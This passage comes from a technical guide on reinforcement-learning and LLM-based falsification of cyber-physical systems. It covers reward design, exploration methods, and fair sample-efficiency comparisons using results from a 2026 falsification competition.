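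Another option, in the last row of the table, is to reward each step by how far it lowers the minimum reached so far. These rewards add up to the total fall, so they rank episodes with the same starting value exactly by robustness. The agent gets no reward for steps that set no new low, and its observations must include the current low because the next reward depends on it. The ranking is exact only without discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, ten steps make little difference, but a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value.

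Units matter for the same reason as sharpness. If an engineer measures AT1's margin in units of speed, a car travelling at 100 has a margin of 20, and e^(−20) is about two billionths. In the single-precision arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, every margin above about 17 gives a reward of exactly −1, so the agent gets the same reward at a speed of 20 as at 100. The engineer can run a few random episodes first to see how much the lowest margins vary, then divide the margin by a number of that size.

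The 2018 reward also doesn't capture near misses between steps. A car may approach the limit halfway through a ten-second step and slow down before the algorithm reads its speed. Safe steps also earn negative rewards, so if some inputs crash the simulator and end the episode early, the agent can raise its return by choosing them. Episode lengths in the logs then fall, but the lowest robustness doesn't change.

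### How a poor design shows in the logs

Requirements about gears often give a flat reward. Suppose "the car is in first gear" scores +1 when true and −1 when false. A requirement built only from such statements has a robustness of +1 until the car violates it, so every safe step earns −0.63 whatever the agent does. In the logs, safe episodes with very different inputs have identical returns.

Akazaki and colleagues tested a requirement that the car stay in first gear for about a second after shifting into it. They ran each method 20 times, with up to 200 episodes per run. Their better agent on this requirement used A3C, in which several copies of the agent learn in parallel and draw actions from a learned distribution. It found a violation in 75% of runs, against 85% for the cross-entropy method, an optimiser that repeatedly samples new tests around its best ones. The median number of episodes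 was 67.5 for A3C and 26.5 for cross-entropy. The researchers suggest that learning is less effective here because all the variables are discrete. However, a flat reward does no harm when violations are common. On a similar requirement covering all four gears, every method found a violation in a median of one or two episodes.

ATheNA, a competition tool, lets an engineer add a hand-written score to the robustness. In the weights listed by Khandait and colleagues, robustness has a weight of zero for the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, AT51 and AT54. The hand-written score for AT51 favours heavy braking and throttle values near 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three control points. ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered the models to write these scores, so the approach needs more than black-box access. When teams could choose the input format, ATheNA found a violation of AT51 in five of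 ten attempts, compared with one for random search. On AT54, ATheNA never found a violation, while random search found one three times.

When signals have different scales, one can mask another, as with the two aircraft, and the agent can learn the wrong behaviour. AT6a requires that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first four. Its robustness is the larger of two margins: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in those four seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,500, the robustness is 500 whether the car reaches 20 or 60, so the return follows the engine speed and shows no relation to the car's speed. The agent learns to keep the engine slow by barely accelerating, which prevents the violation because the car has to reach 35. Dividing each margin by its own limit helps. The engine's margin becomes 0.17, and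 the margin of a car that reaches 20 becomes 0.43. The robustness is now the car's margin, so accelerating lowers it.

Other requirements depend on history that the agent can't see. CC4, one of the chasing-cars requirements, depends on how recently the last two cars kept far enough apart, so the same positions may be close to a violation in one episode and far from one in another. An agent that observes only the positions gets different rewards for the same observation and action. The engineer can search the records for such conflicts. Another sign of the problem is that the network's error in predicting future reward stops falling while it is still large.

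Some agents settle on extreme actions. Besides A3C, Akazaki and colleagues tested DDQN, which estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. DDQN tended to choose extreme values, which don't violate the first-gear requirement, and it found a violation in only 10% of runs. On a speed limit, it found a violation in every run, compared with 65% for A3C, probably because full throttle was enough to break the limit. A histogram of actions shows the problem early, because nearly all the throttle and brake values are at the ends of their ranges.

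A trained policy also tends to produce the same failure with small changes, which matters when engineers continue the search after the first counterexample. If they can describe the known failure as a formula K, they can search for violations of "K or the requirement", so that only a run that violates the requirement without showing K counts. ConBO-LS, a Bayesian optimiser in the competition, does something similar for groups of requirements, dropping each one after violating it and continuing with the rest.

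### Rewarding the step that causes a violation

Sauvik Gon, Atanu Kundu and Rajarshi Ray presented CRLFal and its causation-based reward at HSCC (2026). *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications...* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the "violation causation distance" behind this kind of reward. This distance measures how far the current output is from being a cause of a violation.

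For a comparison such as speed ≤ 120, the distance is the ordinary margin if the comparison applies to the present moment, and the largest possible margin if it applies to any other moment. For "always" and "and", the distance is the smallest among their parts. "A or B" is violated only if both parts fail, so the rule combines the distance for one part with the best robustness the other could still reach.

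If a car under AT1 reaches 115 and then slows to 60, robustness calculated as a running minimum stays at 5, so the reward doesn't show that the car is now moving away from a violation. The causation distance rises to 60. Tang and colleagues call the loss of current information "information masking", and they are mainly concerned with what happens after a first violation. A falsifier stops at the first violation, so causation distance helps it less than it helps a controller that has to keep operating.

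For AT1, the 2018 reward already uses the margin at the current step, so the causation distance adds nothing within the 20-second window. It helps when a requirement depends on later states, as AT51 does. The 2018 method evaluates a shift into first gear only after 2.5 seconds, whereas the causation distance turns negative as soon as the car leaves that gear. The agent can then connect the penalty to the action that caused it, if its steps are shorter than the delay.

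The causation distance doesn't remove every obstacle. With gears scored as +1 and −1, it is as flat as robustness for AT51 until the violation occurs. For AT6a, it stays at its maximum for 30 seconds because the engine speed could still exceed 3,000 rpm and satisfy the requirement. After that, it equals ordinary robustness, in which one signal can mask the other.

CRLFal uses DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions that trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the current output y and produces the next input u. The critic takes y and u and estimates Q(y, u), the expected total discounted reward from that point on. Training repeats the following steps.

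1. The actor's input goes to the simulator, and CauMon, a causation monitor, calculates a reward from the partial run.
2. The agent stores the output, the input, the reward and the next output in a replay buffer that holds 10,000 records.
3. The agent draws 64 records from the buffer and moves the critic's estimate for each towards r + 0.99 × Q(y′, u′), where r is the reward, y′ is the next output and u′ is the actor's choice there.
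4. The agent adjusts the actor so that its inputs score higher with the critic.

Old records stay in the buffer, so the agent can learn from each simulation many times, which matters when the budget is 100 simulations. The actor has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which give it over 40,000 adjustable weights for the car. If the agent acts every five seconds in a 33-second run, 100 episodes produce only about 700 records, and it takes ten episodes to collect a full batch of 64. On AT52, the second-gear requirement, CRLFal needed a median of 4.5 simulations, so learning probably contributed little to at least half of its successes, and the network's initial behaviour may have been enough.

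The competition tested CRLFal only as a complete tool, so its scores don't separate the effect of the reward from that of the networks or the input steps. On the four gear requirements in the fixed format, CRLFal needed fewer simulations than random search for two and more for the other two. Tang and colleagues tested the reward more directly, comparing their method with hand-written and robustness-based rewards on continuous control tasks. They report more stable training and better scores on all three of their measures. But their method also gives the agent a record of the recent past, and their agents were learning to satisfy requirements rather than violate them.

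A causation reward needs the formula, the outputs at every step, and a simulator that can pause for the next input. It doesn't need the system's internal state.

### Adding memory and intermediate rewards

When a requirement depends on history, the direct remedy is to include that history in the observations. Tang and colleagues do this with a τ-MDP, a decision problem in which each state contains a stretch of recent outputs. The state can become very large. CC4 depends on up to 35 seconds of history, which is 3,500 sets of five car positions at the competition's sample step of 0.01 seconds. Tang and colleagues sample the outputs over windows to keep the input to their networks manageable.

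An engineer can often derive a much shorter summary from the formula. For CC4, two timers are enough to show how close the system is to running out of time. One counts how long the gap has been at least 8, and the other how long ago the last acceptable five-second period began. An engineer can calculate both from the outputs, without extra access. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn its own summary instead, but it has to do so from the same limited number of simulations.

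Even an agent that knows the requirement's full history may not observe the system's full state. Two runs of the car can show the same speed, engine speed and gear while the gearbox software is about to act differently. *Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robustness Falsification of Partially Observable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adds predictions to the agent's observations, using a recurrent network trained in advance to forecast the next few outputs. The method needs only the system's inputs and outputs, but if the network's training data comes from new simulations, those should be included in the search's total simulation count.

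The same method rewards the agent for each step, for progress through a phase of the task, and for the final result. Intermediate rewards help when the final result comes too late to guide early actions, but they can change which behaviour is best. If an agent earns a bonus whenever the car passes 100, it may do better by crossing 100 repeatedly than by continuing to 120. Taking the bonus back whenever the car drops below 100 removes this incentive. More generally, the engineer can assign a value to every state and reward only the change in value from one step to the next. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final value minus the initial one, so a detour does not increase the total.

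### Searching through the formula

ForeSee, another competition tool, deals with masking by not comparing signals with each other. Its measure, QB-robustness, computes a number for one chosen part of the formula and treats the other parts only as true or false. On AT6a, for example, a search could track the car's speed numerically and check only whether the engine condition holds.

Some parts are better to follow than others, so ForeSee also searches over which part to follow. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on branches that have given good results. The tree is the structure of the formula. At each "and" or "or", the search picks a part, until it reaches one whose robustness it can measure. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES then spends ten generations looking for inputs that lower this robustness. ForeSee uses the result to update the scores of the branches along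 the path, and it gives rarely tried branches a bonus so that the search doesn't settle on one branch too early.

ForeSee needs the formula and the outputs of complete runs. It chooses each input signal in advance, so it works with simulators that can't pause, but it can't react to what happens during a run. Its tree search doesn't help on AT1, which has only one comparison to follow, so the method reduces to ordinary optimisation. It also can't produce a graded signal for a gear requirement, because every part of the formula it could follow takes only two values.

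### Returning to promising states

Without a useful reward, the search has to rely on exploration. An agent that starts every episode from the beginning and adds random changes to its actions rarely gets far from familiar behaviour. Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber developed for video games with very rare rewards, groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of the cells it has reached, with one way of reaching each. It then picks a cell, returns to it, tries random actions from there, and adds any new cells to the archive.

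Koren and Kochenderfer applied Go-Explore to falsification in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020). They simulated an autonomous car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. Earlier agents for such tests relied on a reward for bringing the car and the pedestrian closer together, but such a distance measure is hard to construct for many systems. Without it, an agent rewarded for likely behaviour, as in adaptive stress testing, may learn to produce ordinary crossings with no collision. Go-Explore found collisions without the distance measure in scenarios where the other reinforcement learning methods they tested failed. They also used the backward algorithm to improve failures that other methods had found. This algorithm trains an agent from points near the end of a known failure and gradually moves the starting point earlier.

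How much this reduces the search depends on how the cells are defined. Suppose an engineer divides the car's speed into 24 bands and combines these with four gears and ten time steps, making 960 cells. With six actions, there are 5,760 pairs of cell and action to try, compared with about 60 million complete sequences. If the simulator can restore a saved state, trying each pair once takes 5,760 steps, as much simulated time as 576 complete runs. But the cells leave out the engine speed, so two states in the same cell may behave differently, and the archive may keep the one that can't lead to a violation.

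Go-Explore needs a way to return to each cell. Restoring a saved state is quickest. Replaying the stored inputs also works in a deterministic simulator, but the search must simulate the first part of the run again each time. If the simulator involves chance, replay may reach a different state unless the engineer also controls the random numbers.

A tree over inputs offers a similar way to reuse earlier runs. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) starts from the observation that simple, coarse signals often violate a requirement immediately or need only small changes to do so. Each node in the tree is the beginning of an input signal, and the search can save the simulator's state there and continue from it later. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) also builds tests from partial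 simulations, using search methods from robot motion planning. One such method, RRT, picks a random target state, finds the nearest state it has already reached and extends the run from there, which pulls the search towards unvisited parts of the state space. Standard RRT needs a measure of distance between states, though this can be much cruder than a measure of distance to failure. The paper's approach can use knowledge of the system as it becomes available but doesn't need any, and it outperformed the alternatives tested on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural network controller.

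### One violation or a high average

Standard reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high average return, but a tester needs only one episode that violates the requirement. Suppose every episode under a cautious policy has a robustness of 0.1, while an erratic policy produces 1.0 in 95% of episodes and −0.2, a violation, in the other 5%. An algorithm that minimizes average robustness would select the cautious policy, because its average is 0.1 and the erratic policy's is 0.94. Yet the cautious policy never finds a violation, while the erratic one has a 99.4% chance of finding one within 100 episodes. Replacing the 2018 reward with an exact minimum doesn't solve this, because the algorithm still averages over episodes.

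Tree search has the same difficulty. In a game, Monte Carlo tree search scores a move by how often it leads to a win, but a falsifier stops at the first violation, so it never collects those statistics. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* instead uses the lowest robustness found in each branch. It also questions whether that number belongs in the usual formula for balancing exploration and exploitation. A branch with no violation so far may still contain one, so a poor result is weak evidence against it.

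For the same reason, a rising average return is a poor sign of progress. The engineer should log the lowest robustness in each episode and the lowest so far, and compare settings by how many simulations they take to reach a violation. If the average return improves but the lowest robustness so far does not fall, the agent is probably just producing near misses more consistently. Adding randomness to its actions or restarting with a new network may then help more than further training.

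A high average is worth having when the simulator is random and a violation has to be reproducible, or when engineers plan to reuse the policy on the next version of the system. In the second case, they should also keep some older copies of the policy, because an earlier, less specialised copy may be a better starting point once they have fixed the failure that the final policy learned to cause.

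## Measuring sample efficiency against a fair baseline

A learning agent takes more work to set up than random search, so it is worthwhile only if it finds counterexamples in fewer simulations. Published comparisons often overstate this advantage. Some leave out the simulations used for training, others average only over successful runs, and in one case the baseline failed to register most of the violations it caused. When failed runs are corrected for, CRLFal, the reinforcement learning tool in the 2026 competition, still clearly beats random search on 11 of the 16 requirements it attempted. Its published results do not include the number of simulations used for tuning.

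### A procedure for comparing methods

1. Give every method the same simulator, requirement and input format.
2. Save the input from every test and check all of them with the same violation detector.
3. Include uniform random search.
4. Count every simulation, including those that produced training data, trained the agent or helped to choose its settings.
5. Repeat each search with many random seeds.
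6. Divide the total number of simulations, failed runs included, by the number of runs that found a counterexample.

Comparing search methods that ran with different input formats can make one look better than it is. CRLFal's developers ran it only in the competition's fixed format, but Khandait and colleagues copied its results into the table for the free format, where teams choose their own signals. In that table, CRLFal succeeds ten times on AT51, the first-gear requirement, and random search succeeds once. In the fixed format, random search also succeeds every time, and it needs half as many simulations as CRLFal.

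Some preparation is done once and reused across many searches. If it takes F simulations and reduces the number needed to find a counterexample from r to c, the savings equal the initial F simulations after F/(r − c) counterexamples. A team that tests every new build of a controller may find that many, but an engineer checking one requirement on one model probably won't.

A comparison needs many seeds because search length varies so much. For random search, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, so an average over ten successful runs has a standard error of about 32%. If both methods vary this much, ten runs of each can't reliably show which is faster unless one is about 2.4 times as fast as the other. Detecting a twofold difference with 80% probability takes about 33 runs of each.

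### Charging for failed runs

Suppose a search finds a counterexample within its budget B with probability q, and an engineer restarts it with a new seed after every failure. On average, (1 − q)/q failed runs come before the first success. Each costs B simulations, and the successful run costs S on average, so the expected cost of a counterexample is S + B(1 − q)/q. With k successes in n runs, the estimate of q is k/n and the cost becomes

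(kS + (n − k)B) / k.

If no run succeeds, the formula would divide by zero, so the result should read "none in nB simulations".

S, the average number of simulations in successful attempts, can be misleading on its own. AT6b requires the car's speed to stay below 50 for eight seconds if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds. ARIsTEO, a tool that searches a fast approximation of the system and checks promising inputs on the original, violated AT6b in four of ten attempts in the fixed format, after 982 simulations on average. The six failed attempts used 1,500 each. ARIsTEO therefore needed about 3,230 simulations per counterexample, while random search succeeded every time and needed 472. Judged by S, ARIsTEO needs about twice as many simulations as random search, but it needs about seven times as many when the failed attempts are counted.

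That figure is very uncertain because four successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Across that range, ARIsTEO would need between about 1,500 and 11,800 simulations. The corresponding range for random search is roughly 280 to 980. The ranges don't overlap, so random search still needs fewer simulations, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

The correction also makes searches with different budgets comparable. If random search had a limit of 100 simulations on AT6b, it would succeed in about 19% of runs, and the successful runs would take 48 simulations on average. Looking only at those runs would make random search seem ten times as fast as it is. Counting the 100 simulations used in each failed run brings the figure back to 472 simulations per success.

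Authors don't always treat failed runs the same way when they report averages, even within a table. For CC4, one of the chasing-cars requirements, one entry in the competition's results has one success in ten runs, a mean of 1,387.3 and a median of 1,500. The mean and median of a single success would be equal, so this entry probably counts the nine failures too.

### The original experiment

Akazaki and colleagues partly accounted for failed runs by recording each as 200 episodes, the full budget. They ran each method 20 times on each of nine requirements and reported the median number of episodes. The better learning agent needed significantly fewer episodes than the better optimiser on five requirements, which the table shows, and significantly more on one, the first-gear requirement.

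| Requirement | Better learning agent | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed limit | 16.5 | 118.5 | 200 |
| Engine and vehicle speed limits | 11.5 | 118.5 | 200 |
| Vehicle speed limit after a period of low engine speed | 3.5 | 160.5 | 119 |
| Vehicle speed limit | 63 | 200 | 200 |
| No 20 seconds at high engine speed outside fourth gear | 12 | 200 | 200 |

A median of 200 means that at least half of the runs failed. It doesn't measure how many episodes those runs would have needed, so the true gap may be larger than the one in the table.

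Two features of the design make the result harder to use. Akazaki and colleagues tried time steps of 1, 5 and 10 seconds and reported the best one for each method, but an engineer with a new system would have to run those trials first. The researchers also left out the one-second step on three of the requirements, because the learning agents performed badly with it and had not finished after five days.

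The study also has no random search baseline. In the 2026 competition, random search violated AT2, an engine speed limit, after 19 simulations on average. The two experiments may use different limits, so that number isn't directly comparable with the 16.5 in the table. Still, it shows that beating simulated annealing and cross-entropy is weak evidence, because both may be worse than random sampling.

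### A baseline that missed its own collisions

Haq and colleagues (2023) reported that MORLOT, their reinforcement learning tool for testing self-driving software, outperformed random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that the advantage came from how the random baseline detected collisions.

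The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. The testing agent controlled the weather, a pedestrian and a vehicle in front of the car, and tried to make the car violate six requirements, such as staying in its lane and not hitting the vehicle ahead. The researchers ran each method 20 times on each of three routes, with four hours per run.

MORLOT's published code contains a setting that determines how the program detects violations. With the default value, random search detected violations only from the distances between objects. When the simulator's sensors registered a collision, the measured distance was often still slightly above zero, so the program didn't count the collision. MORLOT used the same value but still counted these collisions, because its code set the distance to the violation threshold whenever a sensor reported one. The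 table shows the average number of violations per run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random search with collision sensors | Random search with distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, Giamattei and colleagues found no significant difference between MORLOT and random search in how many of the six requirements the two methods violated or how quickly they did so. The problem could have been noticed earlier, because random search recorded no collisions with the vehicle ahead in any of its 60 runs with distances only, but averaged 9.2 per run with sensors on the left-turn route alone.

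MORLOT had learned very little. It stores its estimates in a table with one row per state, and it identified each state by the exact values of 19 variables, most of them continuous. Almost every state was therefore new, so the table grew nearly as fast as the number of actions and the agent could seldom reuse its estimates. It also spent much of its time trying to cause collisions with fixed objects such as road signs, because being near them earned a high reward, but no run in the replication caused such a collision.

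Giamattei and colleagues then improved the agent by replacing the table with a neural network, using an algorithm called DQN, and giving the agent a single goal, a collision between the car and the vehicle ahead. It caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. All three differences were statistically significant. The agent did all its learning within the four hours, so the comparison includes training time.

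The left-turn result comes from the reward, which rises as the two vehicles get closer. The agent therefore learned to steer the front vehicle towards the car, but on this route that rarely led to a collision. Under random actions, the front vehicle mostly drove straight on, hit an obstacle at the start of the bend and stopped with its rear in the lane, where the car ran into it.

### Training and preparation outside the count

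Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, with the cross-entropy method. In both scenarios, an attacking vehicle drives in front of others that use adaptive cruise control and must make them crash into each other while staying safe itself. The table gives averages over four repetitions of 1,000 tests. The last column is calculated from the other two.

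| Scenario | Method | Counterexamples per 1,000 tests | Seconds per simulation | Counterexamples per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| | Soft actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| | Soft actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the agent is more sample-efficient in the multi-lane scenario. But each of its simulations took about three times as long as one from the cross-entropy method, so cross-entropy found two and a half times as many counterexamples per hour.

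The paper does not state whether the 1,000 tests include the agent's training. If they don't, the agent's lead over cross-entropy, 155 counterexamples to 118, may disappear once training is counted. Suppose training took T simulations and produced no counterexamples. Cross-entropy could use those T simulations to find counterexamples, and at the reported rates the agent would need about 3.2T tests after training to catch up. If training took 10,000 simulations, that would be about 32,000 tests.

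The number of counterexamples is also a different measure from the search effort needed to find the first one. An engineer may learn less from hundreds of nearly identical crashes than from a few dozen different ones. Chang and colleagues measured variety in two ways. The agent did somewhat better on both in the platoon scenario, but the results were mixed on the highway. They didn't include random search, so it isn't clear how hard either scenario is.

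*Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robustness Falsification of Partially Observable Cyber-Physical Systems* describes its pretraining but leaves it out of the claimed saving of 50.2%, which is based on the median number of episodes in the searches alone. Before any search begins, the method's forecasting network learns from 10,000 simulated sequences of 200 steps for each model. Each search has a budget of 200 episodes. The authors call the pretraining overhead negligible for any one search because later searches share it.

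On CC3, one of the chasing-cars requirements, the new method succeeded in every run, with a median of 8 episodes. Simulated annealing succeeded in 88% of runs, with a median of 30. If we treat the median as a mean and include the episodes used in failed runs, it needs about 57 episodes per counterexample, or about 49 more than the new method. If a pretraining sequence is equivalent to about one episode, the new method makes up for its 10,000 sequences after roughly 200 searches. Random search succeeded in 41% of runs, with a median of 127, and needs about 415 episodes per counterexample by the same calculation. Compared with random search, the new method makes up for its pretraining after about 25 searches. The study has five requirements for this model, and an engineer would normally stop after one counterexample for each.

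The study's ablations give better evidence that its design works. On CC3, the success rate fell from 100% to 65% without the new reward and to 15% without the predictive network. On CC4, even the full method succeeded in only 24% of runs with one agent and 36% with the other. At a 24% success rate, finding each counterexample takes an average of about 630 episodes of failed runs, in addition to the successful run.

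The success rates reported for the engine model also have a problem. The paper describes 20 runs of each experiment but gives rates such as 87% and 82%. Twenty runs can only produce multiples of 5%, so these figures can't be simple success rates from those runs.

Reinforcement learning isn't the only method that needs preparation before the search. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, which replaces the system with a surrogate model and searches that. For the car, generating the data for a neural network surrogate took 21 minutes and training it took four hours. In the competition, the developers used a decision tree, which needs less preparation. They found the smallest amount of initial data with which the search still succeeded by trial and error. Those trials also used simulations, but the results don't include how many.

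### The 2026 competition, with failures charged

The table applies the correction to random search and three of the tools in the fixed input format. Each failed CRLFal run uses 100 simulations, the limit its developers set, and every other failed run uses 1,500. ForeSee uses tree search to choose which part of the formula to follow. GLLMPro uses a large language model to propose inputs.

| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
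|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | None in 15,000 | 31 | 848 | 1 |
| AT2 | 19 | 21 | 695 | 1 |
| AT51 | 21 | 41 | 34 | 36 |
| AT52 | 74 | 13 | 51 | 14 |
| AT53 | 1.5 | 13 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| AT54 | 48 | 23 | 40 | 161 |
| AT6a | 157 | 34 | 108 | 31 |
| AT6b | 472 | 53 | 252 | 483 |
| AT6c | 327 | 35 | 149 | 614 |
| AT6abc | 149 | 43 | 163 | 351 |
| CC1 | 16 | 5.1 | 39 | 2.4 |
| CC3 | 20 | 14 | 14 | 3.7 |
| CC5 | 37 | 4.5 | 52 | 894 |

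On the other three chasing-cars requirements, CRLFal needed 4 simulations to violate CC2, 69 for CC4 and 40 for CCx. Random search needed 12 for CC2 and 1,397 for CCx, and never violated CC4.

If we ignore differences smaller than 2.4-fold, CRLFal does better than random search on 11 requirements, worse on AT53 and about the same on the other four. The 11 better results aren't independent evidence, because AT6a, AT6b and AT6c differ only in their speed limits and time windows, and AT6abc combines them. Still, CRLFal's advantage is large where violations are hard to find by random search. It found a violation of AT6b within 100 simulations in all ten attempts, whereas random search would do so in about one attempt in five.

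On AT53, by contrast, random search usually finds a violation on its first or second test, and learning can't improve on that. Running a few dozen random tests first takes little time and may make the agent unnecessary.

How much tuning CRLFal needed is unknown. Khandait and colleagues write that some tools need time-consuming tuning for each experiment, but they don't name the tools. CRLFal's entry lists one set of network sizes and learning settings without explaining how its developers chose them. Even modest tuning could cancel the reduction in simulations on a single requirement. Trying ten settings once each on AT6b, at about 53 simulations a run, would take 533 simulations, more than random search needs to find a counterexample.

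ForeSee's published average on AT2 is 52 simulations, but three of its ten attempts failed, and including the simulations they used raises the figure to 695 per success. On AT2, as on AT1, the tree search has nothing to choose between, so the underlying optimiser probably got stuck. ForeSee was 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as random search on AT6a, AT6b and AT6c, where masking is a problem, but ten attempts are too few to establish any one of those differences.

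The budgets differ in other ways too. ConBO-LS, the Bayesian optimiser, gets 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, so it has fewer per requirement than the other tools. GLLMPro discards duplicates and invalid proposals and counts only the inputs it simulates. This is reasonable for a count of simulations, but it leaves out the time taken by language model calls.

GLLMPro uses the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with low reasoning effort. The prompt contains the requirement, the original signal names and the robustness of earlier tests, and the model may propose up to eight inputs at once. GLLMPro found violations of AT1 and AT2 on the first simulation in every attempt. On the pacemaker, it needed 5 simulations, compared with 1,576 for random search.

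But when the obvious input didn't work, GLLMPro could be much worse than random search. On CC5 it failed in three of ten attempts and needed 894 simulations per counterexample, compared with 37 for random search. On AT6c it needed 614, compared with 327 for random search. Its published average of 239 leaves out the simulations from two failed attempts. GLLMPro needed 351 simulations for AT6abc and only 31 for AT6a, although every input that violates AT6a also violates AT6abc. The model seems to have missed an easy solution because the formula was longer.

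### LLM-Falsifier

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, and tested it in the free input format. The language model proposes one input at a time, and its prompt includes the ten most recent tests. The prompt also gives the requirement, the signal names, sampled output values and the critical time, which is the moment that determines the robustness. For AT1, the critical time is when the car reaches its highest speed within the 20-second window.

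With GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties, against the tools from the 2025 competition. For six requirements, it found a violation on the first simulation in every run: AT1, AT2, CC1, CC2, the F-16 requirement and NNx, which concerns the levitating magnet. A method that starts from numbers alone could not be expected to find violations on the first simulation this consistently.

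LLM-Falsifier often beat its best rival by only a few simulations. That rival was usually FReaK, which learns a linear approximation of the system from simulations and then calculates the most dangerous input. FReaK needed 4.8 simulations for AT1 and 6.2 for AT6b, while LLM-Falsifier needed 1.0 and 4.7. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, needed 31 and 53 in the fixed format. The comparison is rough because the formats differ, but it suggests that reinforcement learning isn't the most sample-efficient approach on these two requirements. On CC4, CRLFal needed fewer simulations than FReaK, 69 against 177.

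LLM-Falsifier ranks tools by success rate, then by average number of simulations. This ranking can count against a tool with a small budget, and LLM-Falsifier's own budget was only 100 simulations per run. On CC4 it succeeded in five of ten runs and ranked third, even though it used slightly fewer simulations per success than FReaK (159, counting those in failed runs).

It found no violations of AT51, AT54, the steam condenser requirement or the magnet requirement with the wider tolerance. On the standard magnet requirement it succeeded in one of ten runs, a search effort of 997 simulations, compared with 39 for random search. Flat robustness gives it little guidance on the two gear requirements, and its smooth input signals probably made AT51 even harder to violate. GLLMPro, whose input signals had sudden jumps, violated AT51 in every attempt.

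Fewer simulations don't necessarily mean a faster search. On the car model, each iteration with GPT-5 mini took 82 seconds on average, so the 4.7 iterations for AT6b take over six minutes. Random search needs 251 simulations in the same format, so it finishes sooner if a simulation takes less than about 1.5 seconds. The method makes most sense for simulators that take minutes or hours per run.

#### What the signal names contribute

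To find out which information mattered, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. The first version lists the inputs only by number and range and gives the robustness of earlier tests. The others add information step by step. The table shows the number of simulations per counterexample, counting each failed run as 100 simulations.

| Requirement | Numbers only | Plus names and requirement | Plus output values | Plus critical time |
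|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 36 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AT6a | 85 | 45 | 15 | 9.7 |
| AT6b | 160 | 62 | 14 | 9.3 |
| CC3 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CC5 | 12 | 159 | 200 | 72 |
| F-16 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| NNx | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The names and the requirement account for nearly all of the improvement on AT1 and CC3, where the model can infer which way to push each input. On AT6a and AT6b, the car has to gain speed without running the engine too fast, and the output values help the model balance the two. On CC5, the extra information made the search much worse. That requirement has several nested conditions, and the smaller model may have inferred a wrong strategy and kept using it.

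The language model did about as well on NNx and the F-16 when it was given only numbers, so names don't explain those results. A model given only the ranges probably starts with simple inputs, such as every value at its maximum or in the middle, and some of these happen to violate the requirement. A fair baseline should therefore try simple inputs too. The "corners and random" baseline of Ramezani and colleagues, which uses no knowledge of cars, found a violation of AT1 with eight inputs after five simulations on average.

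The baseline for NNx is also doubtful. The figures for random search match the competition's published ones, so they probably come from there and not from new runs in LLM-Falsifier's own set-up. In those figures, random search never finds a violation of NNx, while every model in the new study finds one immediately with every prompt. Running random search with the same signals and simulator would show whether NNx is just easy to violate in that set-up.

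#### What the model may already have seen

The benchmarks are public, so GPT-5's training data may include descriptions of these problems or even their solutions. The car model is more than ten years old, its requirements appear in many papers, and the competition publishes its models and validation results online. Neither LLM-Falsifier's experiments nor GLLMPro's check whether the training data included this material.

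The ablation rules out recall from the ranges alone, because the smaller model needed 25 simulations for AT1 in its successful runs when it was given only numbers. Adding the names and the formula would help both a model that reasons about throttles and one that remembers the benchmark. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, explained its first input for AT1 with the words "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed". That sounds like reasoning from general knowledge, but the main results came from a different model, and a model's stated reasons may not show how it reached its answer.

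Two experiments would help separate the explanations. Researchers could keep the names and requirements but change the car so that the well-known answer no longer works, for example by making the engine lose power at full throttle. A model that relies on memory would repeat the old answer, but so might one that relies on ordinary knowledge of cars. The useful measurement is therefore how quickly the model abandons that answer after seeing the outputs. Researchers could also build a new system with equally meaningful names and test the model before publishing anything about the system. If the model still found violations on the first try, prior exposure to the benchmark couldn't be the reason.

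## What a search that found nothing shows

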